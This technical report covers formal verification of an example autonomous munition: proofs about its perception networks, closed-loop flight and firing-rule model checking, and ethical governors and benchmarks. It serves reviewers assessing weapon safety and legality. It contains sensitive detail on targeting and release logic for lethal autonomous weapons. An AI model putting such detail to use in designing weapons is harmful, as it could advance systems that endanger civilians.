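When no geometric formula can produce the images, a second network can learn to generate them. Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 runway images from a flight simulator, with the aircraft up to 11 metres off the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees off course. They then trained a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, against another network trained to distinguish its images from the simulator's.

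Two of the generator's four inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading error, and the other two account for remaining differences, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. Joining the generator to the steering network reduced the verifier's problem from 128 inputs to four. The researchers divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the smallest and largest steering command possible in each. From these they proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a fairly small heading error stays on it. With a heading error below 10 degrees, it also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The result was inconclusive for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

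The proof covers every picture the generator can draw from the chosen inputs, and no others. One of their generators had learned to draw only the stretches of runway between centreline dashes, so a proof about it could have been valid without covering any dashes. The researchers found the fault by using a verifier to find, for each training picture, the closest picture the generator could produce. The share of training pictures with a close enough match is the generator's recall.

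The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because values near the limits produced strange images. Recall hardly changed, so the decision was probably sound. A reviewer should still ask about every such cut, since each one shrinks the set of inputs the proof covers.

Today's verifiers can handle generators if the networks are small. In the competition benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, a generator slants each digit, and Ladner and colleagues report that six tools settled all 72 cases.

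The two groups disagree about which substitute to trust. Katz and colleagues object that complicated scenes often have no exact geometric formula. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that people have tested learned substitutes only on samples, so nothing guarantees that these represent the camera correctly. Both objections are right. No exact formula exists for the example munition, so a developer would have to use a learned generator or a conventional simulator and then argue that its images represent what the camera would see.

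### Camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre

MetaRoom, another competition benchmark, tests whether networks still recognise objects when the camera moves. Its proposers scanned indoor scenes as dense clouds of points, from which a program can calculate the view from any position. The networks sort colour pictures of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 kinds of object. The verifier has to prove that the label stays the same while the camera moves about 0.00001 metres along one axis or turns about 0.00025 degrees. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples to six.

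The example munition flies a hundredth of a millimetre in a fifth of a microsecond, and a turn of 0.00025 degrees moves its aim by less than 2 millimetres at 400 metres. A lawyer who read "99 per cent solved, robust to camera motion" would probably imagine larger movements. Covering one metre of movement in steps this small would take 50,000 proofs. Covering a metre of movement combined with a degree of rotation would take 100 million, or about three years at one second each.

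The verifier receives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the camera's movement, not the movement itself. It has to allow every combination of values within those ranges, including pictures that no camera position produces, so a counterexample may be one of these impossible pictures. The extra pictures also make proofs harder, but so many cases have been settled that somewhat larger movements may well be provable.

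### Searching a simulator for failures

A developer can also use a simulator to look for failures without attempting a proof. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system whose network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a wing camera. They described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, and used the VerifAI toolkit to choose scenes, run them in a flight simulator and record how close each run came to breaking the requirement.

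Six parameters varied: the aircraft's position in two directions, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position, all the failing cases passed, so the hand-written steering rules had not caused the failures. They then retrained the network on new simulated pictures. The best version met the requirement in 86 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.5 per cent. The researchers still considered this far too unreliable for a safety-critical system.

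These results are useful, but they come from a search, which like any test can miss rare failures. VerifAI can concentrate its tests where failures seem likely, and in one experiment it learned to put 79 per cent of them on a 200-metre stretch of runway where the network did badly. This finds more failures for the same effort, but it does not show that the network is safe in scenes that were tested little or not at all.

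The search ran the whole system on images from a full flight simulator, with rain and shadows. Katz and colleagues could prove their property only after replacing the simulator with a small image generator. Reviewers will often face a choice between a proof about crude images and a search through realistic ones, and it makes sense to ask for both.

### Contracts on perception error

A contract states, without describing any images, what one component may assume about another and what it must then guarantee. For the munition, a contract might specify that the recognition network's estimate of a vehicle's position is never more than 5 metres out, in daylight and at ranges under 400 metres. The developer proves that the rest of the weapon behaves properly if the contract holds.

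The steering rule in Katz and colleagues' study shows how this works. With the offset p in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Suppose a contract limits the network's error to 1 metre in p and 2 degrees in θ. The steering angle can then be wrong by at most 0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62 degrees. As long as the network meets the contract, this bound holds for every picture the camera could take, because the calculation doesn't depend on the picture. An engineer can use the bound to work out how far the aircraft might drift.

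The contract itself remains unproved. Someone has to check it by comparing the network's estimates with measured positions, and the comparison covers only the pictures in the trial. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's complaint about substitutes tested only on samples therefore applies here too. Developers can at least choose the contract sensibly by working backwards from the proof to the weakest condition it needs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses this task.

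Contracts suit steering better than recognition because a good controller tolerates small errors in a position estimate. A label is either right or wrong, so a contract for the recognition network would need a rule such as "never label a bus as a tracked armoured vehicle in daylight", which is the property the developer could not formally specify in the first place.

### Infrared and radar

The aircraft studies all use simulated visible-light pictures for training, testing or both. TaxiNet's improvement from 55 to 86 per cent is good evidence that simulated training pictures help a network perform better in the same simulator. It doesn't show how either version would perform on a real runway.

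An infrared simulator would need different scene parameters, because a thermal image depends on the vehicle's recent past as well as its position. A tank that drove ten minutes ago looks different from one parked since yesterday, and one that has stood in the sun looks different from one in a barn. S would need numbers for the time since the engine stopped, the hours of sunshine and the temperature of the ground. Ranges for these are easy to write, but calculating the image from them requires a model of how heat moves through armour.

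Radar images are harder to simulate accurately than camera images. Much of the signal comes from corners and edges, and bright points can appear or vanish when the vehicle turns slightly. At a common radar wavelength of 3 centimetres, an open hatch or a fuel drum on the back can change the image. The developer would need a very detailed model of each vehicle, and each heading cell would have to cover a narrow range of angles.

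Sensors can also fail in ways a simulator leaves out. Bukhari and colleagues describe an earlier study of an autonomous racing car with LiDAR, in which sensor faults in real surroundings were a particular limitation.

### What a grid of scenes costs

Suppose the developer divides each scene parameter into cells and runs one proof for each combination of cells. The competition allows 116 seconds for each of the small aircraft-collision networks, which is a convenient but arbitrary unit of time.

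| Scene parameters | Cells for each | Proofs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 32 hours |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 13 days |
| 6 | 10 | 1 million | 3.7 years |
| 6 | 20 | 64 million | 235 years |

Good tools finish most of those cases well within the limit, but a recognition network attached to an image generator could easily need longer. A weapons programme can afford to rent a thousand machines, which would bring the million proofs back down to 32 hours. But each additional parameter multiplies the work by ten, so the extra machines would not help much if the description needed a few more.

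Ten cells are also too few for some parameters. A tenth of a full turn is 36 degrees, and a tank looks quite different after turning that far. The bounds for such a cell would probably be so loose that the verifier would return "unknown". Katz and colleagues used 128 cells for each of their two parameters, and verifying six parameters at that resolution would take about 16 million years.

A sensible developer would use branch and bound instead of a uniform grid, splitting cells only where the bounds are too loose, which might save most of the computation. Dropping parameters also saves computation. Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark on the runway but removed it after experiments showed that it hardly mattered. With ten cells per parameter, removing one parameter cuts the number of cells by a factor of ten, but the justification comes from tests, so the proof partly depends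 on them.

### Whether the pictures are close enough

The proof covers only what the simulator can generate. A verifier might prove that the munition recognises every simulated tank in S without proving that it recognises a real one.

Defenders of the method can reply that the gap is measurable. A developer could photograph real vehicles at known distances, headings and times of day, draw the same scenes, and measure how far each photograph is from its drawing. If the largest distance is r, the developer then tries to prove:

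For every s in S and every x with ‖x − g(s)‖ ≤ r, label(x) = "tracked armoured vehicle"

This covers any real picture within r of its drawing. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of variation in future work. Their recall measurement already partly tests coverage, but it compares the generator with a flight simulator, not real photographs.

The radius r that current certificates cover around a photograph's drawing is too small. A modest difference in brightness, or a change in the weather, is enough to put the photograph far outside it.

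Comparing the network's scores on real and simulated images might work better than comparing the pixels. Suppose the score for "tracked armoured vehicle" never differs by more than 0.1 between a photograph of a bus and a simulated image of the same scene. The developer could then try to prove that every simulated bus scores at least 0.1 below the firing threshold. That margin would allow for the simulator's faults, and a reviewer could understand it without knowing how the simulator works. Developers of autonomous vehicles also have to move from simulation to the real world, and *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) does this with scenario tests.

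The reply therefore has some force, but only for conditions with real photographs. The measured gap is a test result, and a proof that relies on it is no stronger than the test. Smoke, snow and battle damage are among the conditions that would worry a reviewer most, and they probably have the fewest photographs.

### Noticing a missing parameter

A missing parameter is dangerous because the proof looks complete without it. The two taxiing studies illustrate this. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons. The pictures showed the aircraft's own shadow entering the frame soon after midday and moving across it. When they ran the same scenes with shadows switched off, the erratic results disappeared. A year later, Katz and colleagues published their proof for a similar network. Their generator did not take time of day as an input, and they left other times and weather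 to future work. Their theorem is correct, but an airport could not use it to decide whether the aircraft may taxi at three in the afternoon.

The simplest way for a reviewer to look for such gaps is to compare the list of scene parameters with the proposed conditions of use, which takes no mathematics. If the munition will be used in winter and no parameter describes snow, the proof does not cover snowy scenes.

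If two test flights have the same values for every listed parameter but the network's scores differ a lot, something outside the list must be causing the difference. The reviewer can ask for repeated flights with matching parameters, and for the real photographs that differ most from anything the simulator drew. If most of those photographs show mud on the hull, mud is probably the missing parameter.

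It also helps if the people who look for gaps did not build the system. Boeing gave the university researchers TaxiNet without telling them which pictures it was trained on, so they did not know in advance where its weaknesses might be. One failure they found was about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a crossing runway hides the markings. Katz and colleagues' training pictures came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway.

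The largest gap for the example munition is likely to be in the simulator's list of vehicles. A developer can buy or build three-dimensional models of tanks because there are only so many types, but the 99 vehicles that the munition should leave alone could be almost anything. The simulator may include buses, lorries and excavators but not a farm tractor with steel plates welded to its cab. A proof that no simulated vehicle other than a tank scores above the threshold would not cover that tractor, so the reviewer should ask for the full list of vehicle models and compare it with what people drive in the area.

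## Proving where a learned flight controller can take the weapon

If the example munition steers by satellite navigation rather than a camera, a developer can specify its steering network's inputs without having to describe images. But a reviewer cares less about any single command than about where the munition ends up after thousands of them. Each command changes the inputs the network uses for the next one.

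### Closing the loop

Several times a second, the steering network receives the munition's state, which includes its position, heading, speed and whatever else affects its motion. The network issues a command, the munition moves under that command and the wind, and the network receives the new state. Engineers call this a closed loop. Open-loop proofs, like those for the competition's ACAS Xu cases, cover a single run of the network from input to output.

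To verify the closed loop, the developer adds a model of the vehicle, usually equations for how the state changes under each command. The verifier then tries to calculate the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from given starting states under given disturbances. It can rarely calculate this set exactly, so it calculates a larger one that certainly contains it. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

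For the example munition, let x be the sideways deviation from the centre line of its corridor, on a scale where the edges are at −1 and 1. At each step the network's command removes half the deviation, and the wind and other errors add or subtract up to 0.2:

next x = 0.5x ± 0.2

If the munition starts anywhere in the corridor, its deviation after one step is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The bound falls to 0.55 after two steps and 0.475 after three, and it keeps shrinking towards 0.4, where the command removes 0.2 and the wind can add 0.2 back.

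If stronger wind raises the disturbance to 0.6, a munition at the edge can reach 0.5 × 1 + 0.6 = 1.1 after one step, so the proof for a limit of 1 fails. Better verification software would not help, because the munition really can exceed the limit, and more gusts could take it almost to 1.2. The developer can still prove a limit of 1.2, or keep the limit of 1 for disturbances up to 0.5. A reviewer could turn the second result into a maximum wind speed for launch.

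### Why the bounds grow

The arithmetic above is exact because the example is simple. The 0.5x is the sum of the old deviation x and the command −0.5x. A crude verifier that uses plain intervals would bound each one separately, so its bound after one step would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, and it would have to start the next step from there.

| Step | True largest deviation | Crude bound |
|---|---|---|
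| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 10.2 |

The munition is settling down while the crude bound suggests that it could be ten corridor half-widths off course.

Good verifiers track how the command depends on the state, but they still have to widen their bounds a little at each step because of undecided units in the network and the sines and cosines in the equations of flight. The effect of this widening depends on whether the control loop shrinks or magnifies deviations. If each step added 0.05 to the munition's bound, the bound would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.4, because the steering halves existing errors at each step. In a system that neither shrinks nor magnifies deviations, the same 0.05 would add up to 5 after a hundred steps. If each step magnifies deviations, the errors grow exponentially.

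A developer could avoid the repeated rounding by chaining one copy of the network per step and verifying the whole chain at once. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* that k steps then need a network k times as large, and that the verifier's running time may grow exponentially. At ten commands a second, a ten-minute search would need 6,000 copies.

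### Invariants and barrier certificates

Some proofs use an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside, instead of following the system step by step. The corridor is an invariant in the lighter wind, because every x between −1 and 1 leads to a next x between −0.7 and 0.7. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the proof holds for a flight of any length. In that wind, the range from −c to c is an invariant whenever 0.5c + 0.2 is no more than c, which is true when c is at least 0.4. In the stronger wind, c has to be at least 1.2.

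Sun and colleagues used this idea for their LiDAR robot. They divided its possible states into cells and checked, for each pair of cells, whether the network could take the robot from one to the other in a single step. They marked the cells containing obstacles as unsafe, then marked every cell from which the robot could enter an unsafe one, repeating this second step until they found no new cells. The remaining cells form an invariant, so a robot that starts in one never hits an obstacle. The method is conservative and may reject some safe starting points.

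The method was also slow. A preliminary step for one region of the floor took three and a half hours for a network with 182 units in two layers, and about as long for one with only 62 units in three layers. Even a simple floor plan, with eight corners and eight lasers, has 111 regions. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and did not report a finished safe set for a whole floor.

A barrier certificate is a formula that marks the boundary of an invariant. Its value must be zero or less in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and it must never go from zero or less to above zero in one step. If such a formula exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state. B(x) = x² − 1 meets these conditions for the corridor in lighter wind.

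Barrier certificates are more useful when the state has several variables. Suppose that the munition weaves from side to side, and that each step turns some of its deviation x into sideways speed v and back again, on suitable scales:

next x = (x + v)/√2

next v = (v − x)/√2

x and v both start between −1 and 1. A verifier that stores a separate range for each variable has to widen both ranges by a factor of 1.41 at every step, so after ten steps it can prove only that x lies between −32 and 32. But x² + v² starts at no more than 2 and never changes, as multiplying out the two equations shows. B = x² + v² − 2 is therefore a barrier certificate against any deviation above 1.5, and the munition never deviates by more than 1.41.

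Finding such a formula is the hard part. Developers can train a second network to serve as the certificate, and an ordinary verifier then has to check its conditions for only one step. Two groups of cases in the 2026 verification competition are of roughly this kind, as Ladner and colleagues describe them. One has 12 cases on neural certificates for control systems, with two to six input variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The other has 80 cases on the stability of a controller, with six input variables and 275 parameters. Stability proofs use a Lyapunov function, which is closely related to a barrier certificate and must keep falling in value until the system settles. For the munition, the size of x would work as a Lyapunov function, since it falls at every step while it is above 0.4.

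Six variables are enough to describe simple sideways motion, but a full description of an aircraft in flight usually takes twelve, for its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation.

### What current tools can prove

A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, covers closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, not all of which every tool attempted. The largest controllers have no more than about 1,000 units, which is much smaller than an image network but plausible for steering a small aircraft. Five benchmarks give an idea of the range:

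| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 seconds | Proved by all four tools, each in under 4 seconds |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 seconds | Proved by two tools |
| Simple aeroplane | 12 | 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 seconds | Proved by one tool, for smaller starting ranges |
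| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 seconds | No proof for the full starting range |

The quadrotor is the closest to the example munition. Its position and speed may each start up to 0.4 units from zero in three directions. The tool CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, divided the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth as wide, which leaves a trillionth of the original region. A developer could truthfully report "quadrotor controller verified" in all three cases, so a reviewer has to ask which starting region the proof covered.

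The quadrotor's equations also have no term for wind. A wheeled-robot benchmark does include a disturbance, but it never exceeds 0.0001. Wind would be one of the main reasons to want a proof for a light munition flying at 50 metres per second.

Small systems can also be hard. In the docking benchmark, CORA's simulations look stable, but the reachable set it computes "explodes over time". JuliaReach could finish the proof only after halving the range of starting speeds. The cart and pole have only four variables, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that these frequent steps loosen the bounds. Results have hardly changed since 2025, apart from some faster running times.

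Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it faster to verify. One benchmark has two controllers that drive a robot around an obstacle, one trained each way. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained on points and about two seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

Verification results can also depend on small modeling choices. Three of four tools proved that a controller keeps a pendulum within its limits. The fourth, immrax, found a violation because it models the network as reacting continuously instead of 20 times a second. In another benchmark, a collision-avoidance network tells a pilot when to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below, CORA proved the encounter safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but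 found a near collision with the same network if the pilot always picks the worst. In a munition, the autopilot takes the pilot's role, so a proof about the steering network needs a realistic range for how quickly the munition responds.

### How ACAS Xu failed in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks together prevent collisions between aircraft. They simplified the problem as far as they reasonably could, assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft receiving advisories obeyed them at once, and the other aircraft flew straight. Both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the networks gave a new advisory every second.

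An encounter starts when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, about 18.5 kilometres, which is just outside the system's range. It ends badly if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran worked backwards from the bad endings:

1. Divide all the bad endings into small cells, 1,267,200 of them at first.
2. For each cell and the advisory that led into it, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
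3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep the ones in which they really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, or until the chain reaches a state where the aircraft are out of range.

To make step 3 finite, Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before giving it to the network. The verifier then only has to run the network on each grid point, so the method works for a network of any size or type. A chain that reaches the start is a collision in the rounded system. They replayed it on the original system and, if no collision happened there, halved the grid spacing and tried again.

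The first attempt usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the network's aircraft was flying at about 43 metres per second and the other aircraft at 339. The network ordered a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own was too slow to avoid the collision. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent such collisions.

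In the second, worse case, the other aircraft was coming up from behind at 335 metres per second, and the slower one had already cleared its path. At their starting speeds, they would have passed about 1,300 metres apart if neither had turned. The networks commanded a right turn, kept the slower aircraft turning for most of a minute, and brought the two within 77 metres of each other.

A third collision took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the collision, the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are opposite ends of the network's input range, and its advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

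One proof did succeed. It showed that the rounded system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 metres per second), across the other aircraft's full range of speeds. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It covers the original networks only if the developer builds the rounding into the fielded software, and it checks for collisions once a second rather than continuously. At slightly lower speeds, the original system collided again.

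Random testing would have made the controller look far safer. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch had 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the height difference was closing, most batches had none, and the average was 0.07. In 150 million same-height encounters, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than about 138 metres per second, but the backward search found a collision at 269 metres per second.

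These results show that a safety system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. Developers often judge such systems by comparing simulated collisions with and without them, which can hide the collisions a system causes. The results concern an early prototype, so they do not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. The example munition, at 50 metres per second, would also be among the slow aircraft. Its speed is close to the average for aircraft in the simulated collisions, which was about 41 metres per second at equal heights.

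### Why proving the parts is not enough

In the first ACAS Xu collision, the network immediately gave the right kind of command. A developer could have proved that the network orders a turn whenever another aircraft comes within range on this course, and the aircraft would still have collided. Open-loop properties don't cover how far the aircraft moves before the turn takes effect, or what the network will order a second later.

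The same gap affects the steering property from the start of the report, which requires the munition to turn inwards whenever it is near the edge of its search area. Suppose it turns at 3 degrees per second, the rate of a strong turn in ACAS Xu. At 50 metres per second its turning circle has a radius of about 955 metres, so a munition heading straight for the edge has to start turning at least that far from it. If the specification defines "near the edge" as within 500 metres, a verifier can prove that the network always commands an inward turn there, but a munition that flies straight at the edge until that point will still leave the area. At 30 degrees per second the radius would be about 95 metres, and the same specification would be adequate in still air.

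A system can also be safe even though one of its parts fails its specification, because a counterexample to an open-loop property may lie in a state that the aircraft never reaches. It is reasonable to ask for proofs about the parts first, because they take relatively little effort and find real faults. But only an argument about the whole loop can show where the weapon goes. A developer can build that argument from separate proofs if each proof guarantees what the next one assumes and the argument includes a model of how the aircraft moves.

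### What a reviewer can use

These methods are best suited to proving that the munition stays inside its search area. An invariant or barrier certificate covers the whole flight, however long it lasts, so the commander can plan around a boundary that the munition will not cross under the stated winds and position errors. Without a proof about the network, the best general limit on the munition's distance from its launch point is its speed multiplied by its flight time. In still air, a munition that flies at 50 metres per second for ten minutes can be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its launch point, which is of little help to a commander trying to avoid a town.

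A proof about altitude can show that the munition stays out of airspace that civilian aircraft use. It can also support test results for the recognition network. If the developer tested that network only on pictures taken between 200 and 400 metres up, the results apply only while the munition stays in that band, and the proof can show that it does.

Proving that the munition reaches its aim point within a stated error takes a different kind of proof, because the munition has to arrive somewhere as well as avoid places. An attack from 400 metres away lasts eight seconds, which is close to the flight times that current tools can handle, so such a proof may be feasible for a well-behaved controller in moderate wind. A proved miss distance of, for example, 3 metres would help a commander judge which buildings the blast might reach. The developer should also prove that the munition gets to its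 aim point at all, since one that circled indefinitely inside its area would satisfy the other two properties.

The proofs about flight do not depend on what is at the aim point, because the steering network only guides the munition to a place that the rest of the weapon supplies. If the recognition network mislabels a bus as a tracked armoured vehicle, the munition can stay inside its area, keep its height and arrive within 3 metres of the bus, and every theorem about its flight will still be true. The same is true of the abandoned tank and the surrendering crew. In all these cases, a more accurate controller makes an unlawful strike more likely to succeed.

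## Checking the rules that decide when the weapon may fire

The steering network brings the munition to an aim point, and the decision layer determines whether it fires there. The decision layer is a short program that handles a limited number of situations, so a computer can check them all and prove that the program follows a stated rule in each. This method is called model checking.

### Sixty-four states

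The munition's firing rule allows release, the irreversible command to fire, only if the target is confirmed and inside the search area, the time window is open, and no abort has arrived.

To check the rule, an engineer first describes the decision layer as a finite model, which lists the layer's possible states and the steps between them. Each state consists of a phase (search, track, attack or release) and four yes-or-no signals, one for each condition in the rule. Four phases and 16 combinations of signals make 64 states.

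At each step the munition may stay in its phase, move from search to track or from track to attack, or go back to search. It may go from attack to release only if the rule holds, and release ends the run. The signals may change in any way at each step, except that an abort stays on record once it arrives. This allows some impossible events, such as a closed time window reopening, but a rule that holds in all of these runs also holds in the realistic ones.

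The engineer then writes the property in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added words for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "once":

Always (release ⇒ confirmed and inside area and in time and not aborted)

The model checker starts from the eight states in which the munition is searching and no abort has arrived. It adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The total goes from 8 to 32, 48 and finally 49. Only one of the 49 is a release state, and in it all four conditions hold. This proves the property for flights of any length and confirms that the munition can fire.

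The abort signal has to stay true after the radio receives an abort. If it were true only during reception, an operator could abort during the search and the munition could still attack a minute later without violating the formula.

Real decision layers are larger, and each extra yes-or-no signal doubles the number of states. Twenty more signals would give 67 million states, which is still manageable. Replacing only the time signal with a ten-minute countdown in tenths of a second would give 192,000.

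### An abort in the gap

The model assumes that the decision layer reads the signals and fires in the same step. Real software may not work that way. One program might check the rule and then send a message to another program that operates the firing circuit. If the engineer puts one step between check and release, the model checker reaches all 64 states, and 15 of them break the rule. It also prints a run that leads to one of them:

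| Step | Phase | Confirmed | Inside area | In time | Abort arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Track | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule held when the software checked it at step 3. The abort arrived after that check but before step 4, and no program checked it. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and an attack lasts eight seconds, an abort sent at a random moment has about a one in 80 chance of arriving between steps 3 and 4, so a short series of test flights could easily miss the fault.

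The gap is also a legal problem. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe how commanders repeat their legal tests until the "execution moment", the point when they can no longer undo the decision to use force. The duty to call off an attack also lasts until then.

The developer repairs the design by making the program that operates the firing circuit read all four signals itself, in the same step in which it fires. The property requires nothing in the search, track and attack phases. The run starts in search, and the firing program allows a step to end in release only if the conditions hold at that step. The property therefore holds after every step. The model checker again finds 49 states.

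The hardware's timing still has to match the phrase "in the same step". If the receiver takes up to 0.2 seconds to decode an abort, the developer can prove only that the munition never releases more than 0.2 seconds after an abort reaches its aerial. The munition flies 10 metres in that time. A reviewer can write this delay into the instructions for use, and should ask how the developer measured it.

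### Governors and checked programs

Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known attempt to put the rules of war into a component of this kind. Its constraints are prohibitions, drawn mainly from the laws of war, and obligations, drawn from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when to fire. The governor permits lethal force only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, lists three other parts of the architecture. Ethical behaviour control constrains the robot's responses as it generates them, an ethical adapter tightens the restrictions after something has gone wrong, and a responsibility advisor shows operators what they are responsible for.

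Arkin told Robohub that most of the work rests on first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, and that others had used deontic logic, which deals with duties and permissions. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, and he spent the last year building and testing a proof of concept, which was a demonstration rather than a formal proof. It was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department planned to use the system.

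A governor can contain mistakes like any other program. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) point out in *Towards verifiably ethical robot behaviour* that a governor alone does not make it certain that the robot takes the most ethical option. Their governor predicts the outcome of each possible action and applies a set of rules to choose one. They extended an existing verification method to check that the governor is correct.

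*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) then considers situations in which every option is bad. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the resulting program, ETHAN. A planner gives ETHAN several plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would break, and ETHAN ranks them by a policy for the situation. Model checking proved that if ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle, every other available plan is worse. But the labels come from the planner, and the proof doesn't cover whether they are right. If the planner's map leaves out a farmhouse beside a tank, the plan to strike the tank gets no label for civilian harm, and ETHAN may choose it over breaking off the attack, as its policy dictates.

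These proofs are easier to trust if they concern the software that will run on the weapon. For this reason, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving executive decisions to symbolic programs, which people can inspect. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that a tool called AJPF checks the code that will actually run. A developer who checks a hand-made model instead has to show separately that the code matches it, and the model can omit details such as the gap between the check and the weapon's release.

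Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, come closest to a decision layer that covers the whole law of targeting. They separate a cognitive part, which predicts the results of each possible attack and may contain neural networks, from a reasoning part, which applies explicit tests for proportionality, for minimising harm and for choosing between similar targets. They did not build a weapon or prove any theorems, and they take the function that removes unlawful targets as "granted". Kwik and colleagues left formal verification of the reasoning part to later work and proposed checking the cognitive part statistically. The abstract of *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an "experimental verification", which means tests.

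Formal verification would not catch every mistake in such formulas. Zurek and colleagues give each attack a military advantage and a civilian score, which is higher when civilians suffer less. As printed, the attack passes the proportionality test if

advantage ≤ p × civilian score

where p is a fixed number. Take p = 1 and a civilian score of 5. An attack with an advantage of 8 fails, and one with an advantage of 1 passes, although both do the same harm. The earlier paper has the test the right way round, with harm divided by advantage no greater than p. A model checker could prove that the software applies the printed formula perfectly. Someone who knows the law has to notice that the formula is backwards.

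### Benchmarks and machine translation

Recent American work has focused on measurement. In December 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2024), announced seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme, which aims to develop numerical benchmarks for how well autonomous weapons follow human ethical norms. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

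Kitware, one of the seven contractors, contributed to a DARPA-funded benchmark that Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) present in *REBAR*. They tested a simulated drone in 215 configurations as it searched for and reported targets such as a mobile radar. It classified vehicles and people well. But it did badly when it had to avoid marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in the easier configurations, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. This is useful evidence about a missing rule, but it comes from testing rather than formal verification.

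A drone can score higher after failing an item, because failed items drop out of the score. In one of the paper's examples, the drone passes every item in the first run and scores 30, then fails the easiest item in the second run and scores 50. The failure lowers only a separate confidence figure, from 100 to 66 per cent.

Other researchers want language models to translate written rules into logic, which would save much expert labour. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions for robots into temporal logic. The user sets a success rate, and when the model is too unsure to meet it, the system asks a second model and, if necessary, the user. This rate is proven, but the guarantee is statistical. At 95 per cent per rule, the chance that 20 rules are all correct is only about 36 per cent if the errors are independent. That may be fine for a first draft,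 but a lawyer and an engineer would still have to read every formula. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formulas back into ordinary language so that people without formal training can check them.

Language models are also not yet reliable on the rules themselves. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested them on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and found "critical gaps".

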